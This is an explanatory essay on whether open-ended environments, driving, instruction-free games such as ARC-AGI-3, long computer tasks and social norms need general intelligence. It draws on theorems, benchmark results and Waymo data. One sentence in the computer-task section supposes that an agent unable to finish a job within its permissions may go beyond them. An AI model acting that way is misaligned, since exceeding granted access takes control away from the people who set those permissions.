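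Silver and colleagues hold that a single reward number can represent a weighted combination of aims, and they treat methods with several separate rewards as solutions to special cases. In the main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single number can't account for some aspects of intelligence, in living things or in computers, and that agents need to keep different aims apart. For example, the kitchen robot might earn one point for each clean plate and lose five for each broken one. If its owner then inherits some antique china and cares far more about breakages, the robot can't tell from its past totals how to change its habits, because the totals don't separate cleaning from breakages.

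There are also tasks that no reward of the usual kind can express, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves. Such a reward depends only on where a robot is and what it does there, not on what it did before. For example, the task might be to turn the same way at every corner, either always left or always right. If both earn the highest possible reward, then left and right must be equally good at each corner, so a robot that alternates will earn just as much, although it is doing the task wrong.

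Both objections concern the form of the reward, and Silver and colleagues could answer them by allowing more complicated rewards. The step from a rich environment to general ability is harder to defend. Herbert Roitblat complains in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the claim is almost too vague to mean anything, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it without specific evidence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that a general reward can't explain literature, art or religion, and that if each of these has its own reward, the theory is back to treating abilities one at a time.

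The kitchen example also shows that an ability can be useful without being necessary. The best possible cleaning robot would use every ability that made the kitchen even slightly cleaner, so the claim may well be true of a robot that maximises its reward. But a task is AI-complete only if a machine needs general intelligence to do it as well as people do, and people don't keep their kitchens as clean as possible. A robot that never spoke to the children could keep a kitchen as clean as people do by washing up more often.

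### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *General agents contain world models* by starting from what an agent can do. They prove that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, by which they mean a set of estimates of what each action will lead to in each situation.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees the current state. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. There are at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals are sequences of these simple goals, or a choice between several sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number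 of simple goals in its longest sequence.

The agent need not be perfect. For every goal of depth *n* or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. Given these assumptions, anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

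|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 on goals of depth 101 reveals the probability to within 0.08. So does an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 801. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. The proof requires competence at only *n* goals of a particular kind, not at every goal of that depth.

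An environment with two states shows how the calculation works. A door is either shut or open. If the agent pushes the shut door, it opens with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise stays shut. Pulling the open door always shuts it, and the other two combinations change nothing. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 offers the agent a choice of two goals:

- push once, and then, in ten further attempts at pushing the shut door, have it open at most *k* times;
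- pull once, and then have it open more than *k* times in the ten attempts.

The first push or pull shows only which goal the agent has chosen. A good agent will choose the goal more likely to succeed.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | pull |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | pull |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | push |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | push |

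The observer raises *k* one step at a time until the agent switches from pulling to pushing at 7. Richens and colleagues divide the midpoint between 6 and 7 by the number of attempts, ten, which gives an estimate of 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. With ten attempts, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could range from 0.55 to 0.75. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for other states and actions, without looking inside the agent.

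The theorem does not apply to an agent that has only immediate goals. If it wants the door to be open at the next step, it pushes, whether the probability of success is 0.7 or 0.1. Its choices show which action is best but not how often that action works. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, nobody can work out the probabilities from the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead, even if those choices are perfect. A thermostat can keep a room warm without any estimate of how fast the room heats up.

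They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities. Its average error fell from 0.17 for the least experienced agents on short goals to 0.03 for the most experienced on long ones. These agents had an explicit world model from the start, which the method couldn't access. The experiment shows that the method can find an existing model, but not that an agent built without one will develop it.

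Later work removes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only a low failure rate on average, and proves that agents that can't see the whole state must remember enough to make the distinctions their tasks require.

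### Whether a world model is general intelligence

Deep Blue had an excellent world model of chess. For any position and legal move, it could work out the next position without error. But it could do nothing else, because its model covered only a chessboard. An agent can satisfy the theorem in a world with as few as two states, so a world model is not in itself a sign of general intelligence.

Richens and colleagues argue that an agent that has learned certain simple tasks may already have enough knowledge for any other task in the same environment. This is true only in principle, just as the rules of chess contain everything needed for perfect play. Their theorem proves that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. It also sets no time limit on goals that the agent has to reach "eventually".

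The larger gap is that the theorem's environment isn't open-ended, since all its states could be listed and its probabilities never change. Richens and colleagues accept that in the real world an agent often can't learn a good enough model in advance, so it has to keep learning as it acts. Coping with a changed environment also takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a sensor turns on the kitchen light whenever the hall light comes on. A robot that has only ever seen both lights on or both off can plan perfectly well without knowing which controls which. If somebody takes out a bulb, however, the robot needs to know, because removing the hall bulb leaves the kitchen dark, while removing the kitchen bulb doesn't affect the hall.

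### A worm, an ant and some robots

Small animals do well in complicated environments with very little general intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) mainly argue that no computer can master human conversation, but they also criticise a definition of intelligence by Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel. The definition is close to Legg and Hutter's, but it requires complex goals in complex environments instead of a wide range of environments. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm 1 mm long with 302 nerve cells, would qualify as intelligent, because sexual reproduction is a complex goal and a compost heap is a complex environment.

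This is a good objection to the wording, but it doesn't affect Legg and Hutter's version in the same way, because the worm would fail in most other environments. Evolution has fitted it to one way of life, and most of the compost heap's complexity makes no difference to what it has to do.

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* also have to deal with novelty, because each search for food takes a different route. An ant wanders over bare ground, sometimes for hundreds of metres, and then runs almost straight back to a nest hole it can't see. It does this by path integration, keeping a running total of its movements. It gets direction from the sky and distance from something like a count of its steps. If it has walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north, the nest must be 30 metres west and 40 metres south, or 50 metres away in a straight line. The same calculation works for every route.

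If an experimenter moves the ant just before it sets off for home, it runs the distance and direction that would have been right from its old position, then searches for the nest in the wrong place. Ants also learn landmarks, which can help them correct such mistakes on familiar ground. But an ant can get home across open desert with two running totals and no map, because it uses them only to get home.

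Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT on a similar principle in the 1980s. He gave them layers of simple behaviour, each with its own connection from the sensors to the motors, but no central model of their surroundings. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. In 1991, as Richens and colleagues recall, Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour could arise in this way.

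Richens and colleagues take their theorem to rule that out for general agents. Herbert was not a counterexample, because nobody could instruct it to collect the cans from one office, take them to the kitchen and then return for the cups. Brooks may still have been right about how to build robots, because the theorem allows the information to be spread through an agent's behaviour and does not require a separate map or a programmer to supply one.

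### A model trained on taxi routes

A network that learned to give directions in Manhattan shows how well a system can do one job without a usable map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took records of where New York taxis picked up and dropped off passengers, and turned each journey into an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". They trained transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, to predict the next direction. The training data included no map of the city's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

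There were three sets of training routes. One contained the shortest path for each journey. Another contained paths that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, as if there were traffic. The third contained random walks, which wander before they reach the destination. On new journeys, between 96% and 99% of the routes the networks produced were possible to drive. For the network trained on shortest paths, 97% were also the shortest.

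Vafa and colleagues suspected that such scores were too easy to get. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board. They therefore tested whether the networks allowed the same onward routes after two different routes to the same intersection, given the same destination. A driver with a map would do so and score 1. The shortest-path network scored 0.10, the traffic network 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50.

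They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. Some streets were labelled north-west but ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers above the rest of the city. Occasional slips couldn't explain this, because when they introduced random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

Finally, they introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network then had to find a new way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still possible to drive.

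| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that all three networks were far from having recovered the street map, but that now looks wrong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, could accurately identify the taxi's current position from that network's internal activity for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the internal signal for the taxi's position to a place next to the destination, the network usually made the move that would have reached the destination from there. In another test they recovered the correct next intersection for 89% of moves.

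Beckmann and colleagues explain the strange map by errors in tracking the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns and can confuse them on unfamiliar journeys. Training journeys typically began nine moves from the destination, while those used to reconstruct the map typically began 32 moves away. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the success rate on a severe detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the journeys still failed.

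The other two networks had poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could accurately identify the positions of only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the traffic network. The traffic network was as large as the random-walk network, so size can't explain the difference between them. The random-walk network had about three times as many training routes, which may have helped. But random walks also include places and turns that an efficient driver's route never would.

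Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### Complexity, novelty and the range of goals

Complexity matters least of the three. All the taxi networks worked with the same Manhattan streets, and two of them gave excellent directions without learning much of the layout. An agent has to deal with an environment's complications only where its goals depend on them.

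Novelty matters when it makes the agent's rule fail. The ant's rule still works on a new foraging route, but fails if the ant is picked up and moved. After a single wrong turn, whatever the shortest-path network had learned could fail too. An agent that must recover from every kind of surprise needs something more flexible than a rule for the usual case. But if there are only a few kinds of surprise, a designer can add a rule for each or train the agent on examples.

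The range of goals has the strongest support, because the theorem assumes competence at many goals. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. The goals must also differ in kind, however many there are. The taxi networks could be asked for a route between any of 4,580 starting points and 4,580 destinations, or about 21 million journeys, but these were all the same kind of task. Getting to an address is a goal with one step, and the theorem guarantees nothing for such goals. Asking for a route that passes the station twice and avoids Broadway would have tested far more of the map.

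"Acting in an open-ended environment" can therefore be read as broadly or as narrowly as Shapiro's "interpreting an image". If it means doing whatever a person might ask, in places nobody has prepared, then a machine that does it as well as people is generally intelligent almost by definition. But it can also mean doing one job in a place full of surprises, as a driver does, and neither the mathematics nor the evidence from animals gives any reason to think that this requires general intelligence.

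## Driving, games and computer tasks

Driving, playing games and office work all involve situations that nobody could list in advance, and machines now do some version of all three. A machine can succeed at these tasks because people have simplified the environment, because it has trained on so much that little is new to it, or because it can work out new things as it goes along, which is the only one of these explanations that involves something much like general intelligence.

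### Driving and its rare situations

Most driving is routine. The hard part is what engineers call the long tail, an endless variety of situations that are each very rare, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a loose horse on a motorway. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* that people handle such cases with common sense, which machines lack. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla had been promising self-driving cars for years, wrote in July 2021 that general self-driving was hard because it required solving a large part of real-world AI. Although "a large part" is less than all of it, Mitchell and Musk were both claiming that in practice nobody will build a car that can handle the rare situations without first solving a much broader problem. Bar-Hillel had reasoned in the same way about the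 last few per cent of translation.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Each car carries cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Software compares the readings with a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand, which gives the positions of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights ahead. Neural networks, trained on recorded and simulated driving, identify other road users, predict where each will go and choose a path. In ambiguous situations, the software can send a question to Waymo's staff, who look at the camera images and answer it or suggest a route, while the car continues to steer and brake itself.

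Waymo's taxis take passengers only in areas the company has prepared. This is Level 4 on the scale car engineers use, which means the car needs no human driver but works only under set conditions. A Level 5 car could drive wherever a person could.

Within those limits the cars crash less often than people do. Waymo's own researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). They found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer crashes at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, used a broader measure, police-reportable crashes, and found 68% fewer per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according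 to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, but that result probably rests on few miles, since Waymo opened its service there to the public only in 2025.

Crash rates are averages, so they show little about rare situations, just as a language model's average loss shows little about rare, hard words. According to Waymo's own figures, reported by EVwire, its cars had 707 fewer crashes with injuries over the 220 million miles up to March 2026 than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That is about 0.7 such crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.9 for people. If the cars met one additional baffling situation every million miles and injured somebody every time, their rate would rise to about 1.7. This would still be less than half the human rate, even though the cars would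 have failed in every situation that is supposed to need general intelligence.

A self-driving car that can't interpret a situation may also stop, and blocking a junction doesn't count as a crash. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies were delayed. Waymo had prepared the cars for a single dead traffic light but not for an outage across a whole district. In the same month it recalled its software because cars had illegally driven past school buses that had stopped for children. School buses are common, so this was a failure in ordinary driving rather than in the long tail of rare situations.

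Waymo's success comes mainly from a restricted environment and extensive training within it. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, all in five areas and nearly nine tenths in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Most human taxi drivers also know only one city, so the small number of areas is a weak objection. A stronger one is that a human can drive in a country they have never seen, without a prepared map or anyone to ask, and nobody has shown a machine that does this as safely as people do. Driving passengers round a busy city evidently doesn't need general intelligence, because Waymo's cars do it and can do nothing else, but whether driving in an unfamiliar country needs it is still an open question.

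### Games without instructions

Waymo's cars train on the kind of road they will later use. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is meant to make such preparation useless. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

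The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers tried to keep prior knowledge out of the games. The games rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, that some shapes enclose others, and that some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, digits or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers judged two games to be probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the games, 25 are public. Official scores come from 55 hidden games, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, and another 55 are for a competition.

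The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that some untrained people can finish each game, though nobody had to be able to finish them all. It paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it.

The foundation bases its scores on the number of moves rather than time, because its co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. If the median player among those who finished a level took *h* moves and a machine takes *a*, the machine scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above the human score. Taking twice as many moves as the human baseline scores 25%, and taking ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights running from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. A player who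 matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gives up scores (1 + 2 + 3)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%, while one who finishes all five in twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%.

A score of 100% is well above the typical person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The original baseline was even stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch that the foundation was using the second-best of the ten players.

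In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Finishing only the first level of a five-level game at human speed earns 1/15, or nearly 7%, so the models had learned almost nothing about most of the games. Six months later, the best score was close to 100%. The table gives official scores on the hidden games.

| Model | Date of result | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March 2026 | Standard | 0.5% |
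| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | by July 2026 | Standard | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | by July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### One model, two harnesses

The last two rows show results for the same model on the same games, published on the same day. They differ in the harness, the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test.

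A harness can be a hidden source of human knowledge. A team at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with the harness and zero without it. On another game it scored zero either way. The foundation concluded that such results measure the ingenuity of the people who built the harness, and it excluded harnesses made for the benchmark from its official scores.

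However, even a deliberately plain harness determines what information the model keeps. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, was so bad at these puzzles. Models of this type reason privately before they answer, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold no more than 42 grids, while people take about 50 moves to complete one level of a public game.

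OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Neither setting contains any information about the games. With both on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing general settings that every customer can use. The headline's comparison is unsound because OpenAI's 38.3% comes from the public games, while the official 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), comes from the harder hidden ones.

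By the time GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation was reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features offered by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model does.

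| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters when the model has a working memory, but it matters a great deal when the model has none, presumably because it then has to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move. The score of 35.2% for no reasoning looks out of place, since it is twice the score for low effort. It is probably this high because a model that can't reason in private does its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness keeps.

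TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The figures are right, but the headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two memory features in July and managed only 38.3%, on easier games, so the adapter can't have supplied the other 60 points. It let Astra keep what it had already worked out, but the ability to work out the rules came from the model. People also depend on memory, and someone who forgot every thought after each move and had only brief notes would probably do badly too.

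The result for the Standard harness still suggests that Astra is much worse at choosing what to write down for later than at learning the rules. Choosing what to write down is a skill in itself, which people need whenever they hand over a half-finished job. The harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and the foundation thinks a future general system should succeed under those conditions.

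Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a good reason not to rank companies by their adapter scores, but it doesn't affect whether Astra learned the games.

### What Astra did in the games

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that leading models now tend either to grasp how a game works or to fail at it, and that once a model has grasped a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected machines to explore much more than people even when they succeeded.

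Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where things were, what the controls did and which steps to take next. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that on turn 5 the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a separate test with a harness that let it run its own programs, Astra wrote software for a maze game with guards. It began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The software is a world model in the sense of the theorem about agents with many goals, but it is written in code that people can read.

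The comparison with people counts only moves, so it ignores cost and lets a machine reason at any length between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. A machine that needs as many moves as a person may still learn differently. The official recordings contain people's moves but not their thoughts, so *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected reports from players who thought aloud as they played, to compare with the models' records.

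A more serious doubt is whether the model had already practised on similar games. A developer could generate huge numbers of them and train a model until hardly anything in the test was new. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, intentionally or not. During a check of Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the tests' own numbering of colours, although nobody had mentioned either. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 reduce the risk because they differ so much from the public ones, but a score alone can't rule out such practice. The near-zero scores in March and the rapid rise afterwards could reflect a real improvement in learning, a good deal of practice on games of this kind or, most likely, some of both.

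Even so, Astra's score is the strongest evidence here of adaptation to novelty. Nobody gave it the rules, and search alone had got nowhere near human level. The best entry in a 2025 trial competition, a small network that learned which moves would change the picture, scored 12.58% on three hidden games. But the novelty is limited. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games make the same demands on an agent as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. After Astra's result, the foundation put more weight on how the games differ from real tasks. The mechanics are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal. The foundation calls the result a milestone but says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

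### Training on many games

A machine can also become versatile by practising in many different worlds. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent that combines the language model Gemini with the ability to play three-dimensional games. The agent takes in the screen image and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a human player would, so it needs no special connection to each game. It learned largely from recordings of people playing a range of commercial games, and it follows instructions given in ordinary language.

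SIMA 2 can also follow instructions in some games that were not in its training. This is real transfer, and more than Deep Blue or a self-driving taxi could manage. But the new games are a lot like the old ones, since players still walk around, pick things up, cut down trees and make tools, and objects look roughly like what they are. The user also supplies the goal, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover it. SIMA 2's success therefore depends more on a wide range of training, and Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3 depends more on learning during the game.

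Most successes with commercial games fall somewhere in between. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the period its training data covers, so the model can't have read a guide to it. But the game is a sequel, and people have written a great deal about the original.

### Long jobs on a computer

Office software is less strange than an ARC-AGI-3 game, but the jobs people do with it are longer and messier. The best-known early test of such jobs was OSWorld, in which a model operates an ordinary desktop computer. When researchers released it in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By September 2025, Anthropic had reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) explains that a successor was needed because the original tasks were mostly short and narrow.

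According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the new test has 108 professional jobs, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours. They involve several programs at once, specialised software and realistic files, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. For example, a job might be to find the relevant figures in a folder of documents, correct a spreadsheet and enter the results on a website. The agent must find some of the information itself, and in some jobs it must ask a simulated user for details or permission. A program then checks the computer's final state and gives each job a score between 0 and 1.

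Researchers report two averages of these scores, which can differ widely. Partial accuracy is the mean score over all jobs, and binary accuracy is the share of jobs with a perfect score of 1. Suppose each job has 20 steps that earn equal credit, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its partial accuracy will be about 95%, but its binary accuracy will be only about 36% (0.95²⁰). With 50 steps per job, partial accuracy stays at about 95% and binary accuracy falls to about 8%.

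Binary accuracy is the more relevant figure for judging whether a machine does the work as well as people, because someone who delegates a job wants it finished and may not know where the mistake is. But a person who works on a spreadsheet for an hour and a half can easily leave an error too, so a fair comparison has to mark people by the same strict rule. Partial accuracy is more useful for measuring progress, since it distinguishes an agent that failed at the last step from one that never opened the right program.

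Results from different groups are also hard to compare. *LongHorizon-Harness* uses the June 2026 release and all 108 jobs, and lets its agent type commands to the operating system as well as click and type in windows. Most of the official results come from agents that use only the windows. A single command can rename a thousand files, so an agent that has commands may succeed because it programs well, not because it has learned to use unfamiliar software. *LongHorizon-Harness* also uses the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, as the agent, as the simulated user and in the test's own evaluator.

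*RSIAgent* (2026), which tests a system that explores new environments by itself to improve, uses the August release and only the 82 jobs that work offline. The researchers counted one job as a zero because its setup failed and it could not be scored. Each job changes binary accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which matters when two systems have similar scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art on computer use and says it handles the most demanding professional work with unmatched accuracy. "State of the art" means better than other models, which doesn't establish how many 90-minute jobs Astra would finish without a mistake.

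Machines have succeeded at computer work so far mainly because of wide training. Windows, menus, spreadsheets and web forms look much the same everywhere, people have written millions of pages about how to use them, and developers can let a model practise on copies of real programs as often as they like. The agent still has to adapt to each job's files and obstacles, but it rarely has to learn what a button does by pressing it. The test is also more restricted than an office, with imitation websites, a simulated user who is always available, and a virtual computer that the researchers can reset. On a real computer some mistakes are permanent, and an agent that can't finish a job within its permissions may go beyond them.

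## Behaving acceptably among people

An office agent that reads somebody's private messages to complete a spreadsheet has done the job badly, even if the spreadsheet is perfect. People judge conduct largely by social norms, which are shared expectations about how to behave in a given situation. The argument that social behaviour is AI-complete resembles the one about open-ended environments. There are too many norms, with too many exceptions, for a designer to write them all down.

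### Interrupting a conversation

Suppose Ben is talking to a colleague in a corridor, and Ana has something to tell him. A rule such as "don't interrupt" won't help her much. If Ben's taxi is waiting, she should interrupt, and he would be annoyed if she didn't. If the printer is working again, she should leave him alone, unless he needs it to print a ticket before he goes. If the colleague is crying, she should wait a few minutes before mentioning the taxi, but she should still interrupt at once if there is a fire.

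To judge this, Ana has to know how long taxis wait, what Ben is doing that day and what a person in tears needs, none of which is etiquette. She also has to choose how to interrupt. She could stand where Ben can see her and wait for a pause, or begin with "your taxi's here" so that he knows the reason at once. The better choice depends on the office, the country, and whether Ben is her friend or her manager.

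Ana's obligation to help Ben conflicts with her obligation to leave people in peace, and no handbook ranks the two. Norms also change. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday situations and compares the answers with data from twenty years earlier. People had become more tolerant overall, but less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

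Norms are more regular than the corridor example might suggest. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, predict 76% of the variation in norms about 19 contentious behaviours across 42 societies. Their model uses only how much moral concern a behaviour arouses, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. Predicting a society's average opinion is much easier than deciding what to do in a corridor, but the result shows that a short description can capture much of how norms vary between societies.

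### Agreements nobody makes aloud

The cognitive scientist Nick Chater has made the most direct argument that social behaviour needs general intelligence. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, argues that people constantly make small agreements about who does what, what is allowed and what a gesture means. They have no time to negotiate these aloud, so each person works out what they would all agree to if they could discuss it, then acts as if they had. Ana and Ben, for example, have never discussed interruptions, but if they had, they would surely have made an exception for taxis. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, had already proposed this as a general theory of decisions in which one person's best move depends on another's.

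The theory avoids circular reasoning. If Ana tries to do what Ben expects, and Ben expects whatever he thinks Ana will do, neither has a starting point. Asking "what would we agree to do?" gives them both the same one, as long as they use only knowledge that each knows the other has.

Jennifer Misyak, Chater and colleagues tested the idea with a game for two players. Each of three boxes contains either a banana, which earns both players points, or a scorpion, which loses them points. The sender can see what is in the boxes and may mark one of them with a token. The receiver then decides which boxes to open. When both players know that there is only one banana, the sender marks it. When they know that there are two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically switch at once to marking the scorpion, and receivers open the other two boxes. This wins both bananas, whereas marking a banana would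 win only one. The players never discuss the change, and they have a new anonymous partner in every round. Senders switch much less often when they know that the receiver doesn't know how many bananas there are.

The same token can mean "open this" or "don't open this", depending on what the players know about each other's knowledge. In ordinary life, that shared knowledge has no limit. Chater concludes that explaining how people reach agreements is probably no easier than explaining human intelligence as a whole, and that a truly social machine would need to capture that intelligence "pretty much in total". This is the practical reading of "requires". Landgrebe and Smith go further and deny that any computer could master social norms.

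Bar-Hillel made a similar argument about translation. In the banana game, however, the relevant knowledge is small, so a special-purpose program is enough, and Chater cites one by Alan Bundy and colleagues. He also accepts that people reuse old solutions much of the time, and that the statistical learning in language models might account for part of this. His evidence that such models lack social understanding comes mostly from GPT-3, which generated the statement that the sun has one eye.

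A rival theory makes norms look much easier to learn. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that people follow norms by completing patterns, much as a language model does. A person implicitly asks what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and does it. If this is right, Ana only needs enough experience of similar corridors and doesn't have to imagine a negotiation. The theory explains habits and manners more easily than it explains the banana game, where players reverse the meaning of a signal without having seen anyone do so.

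### Intelligence and company

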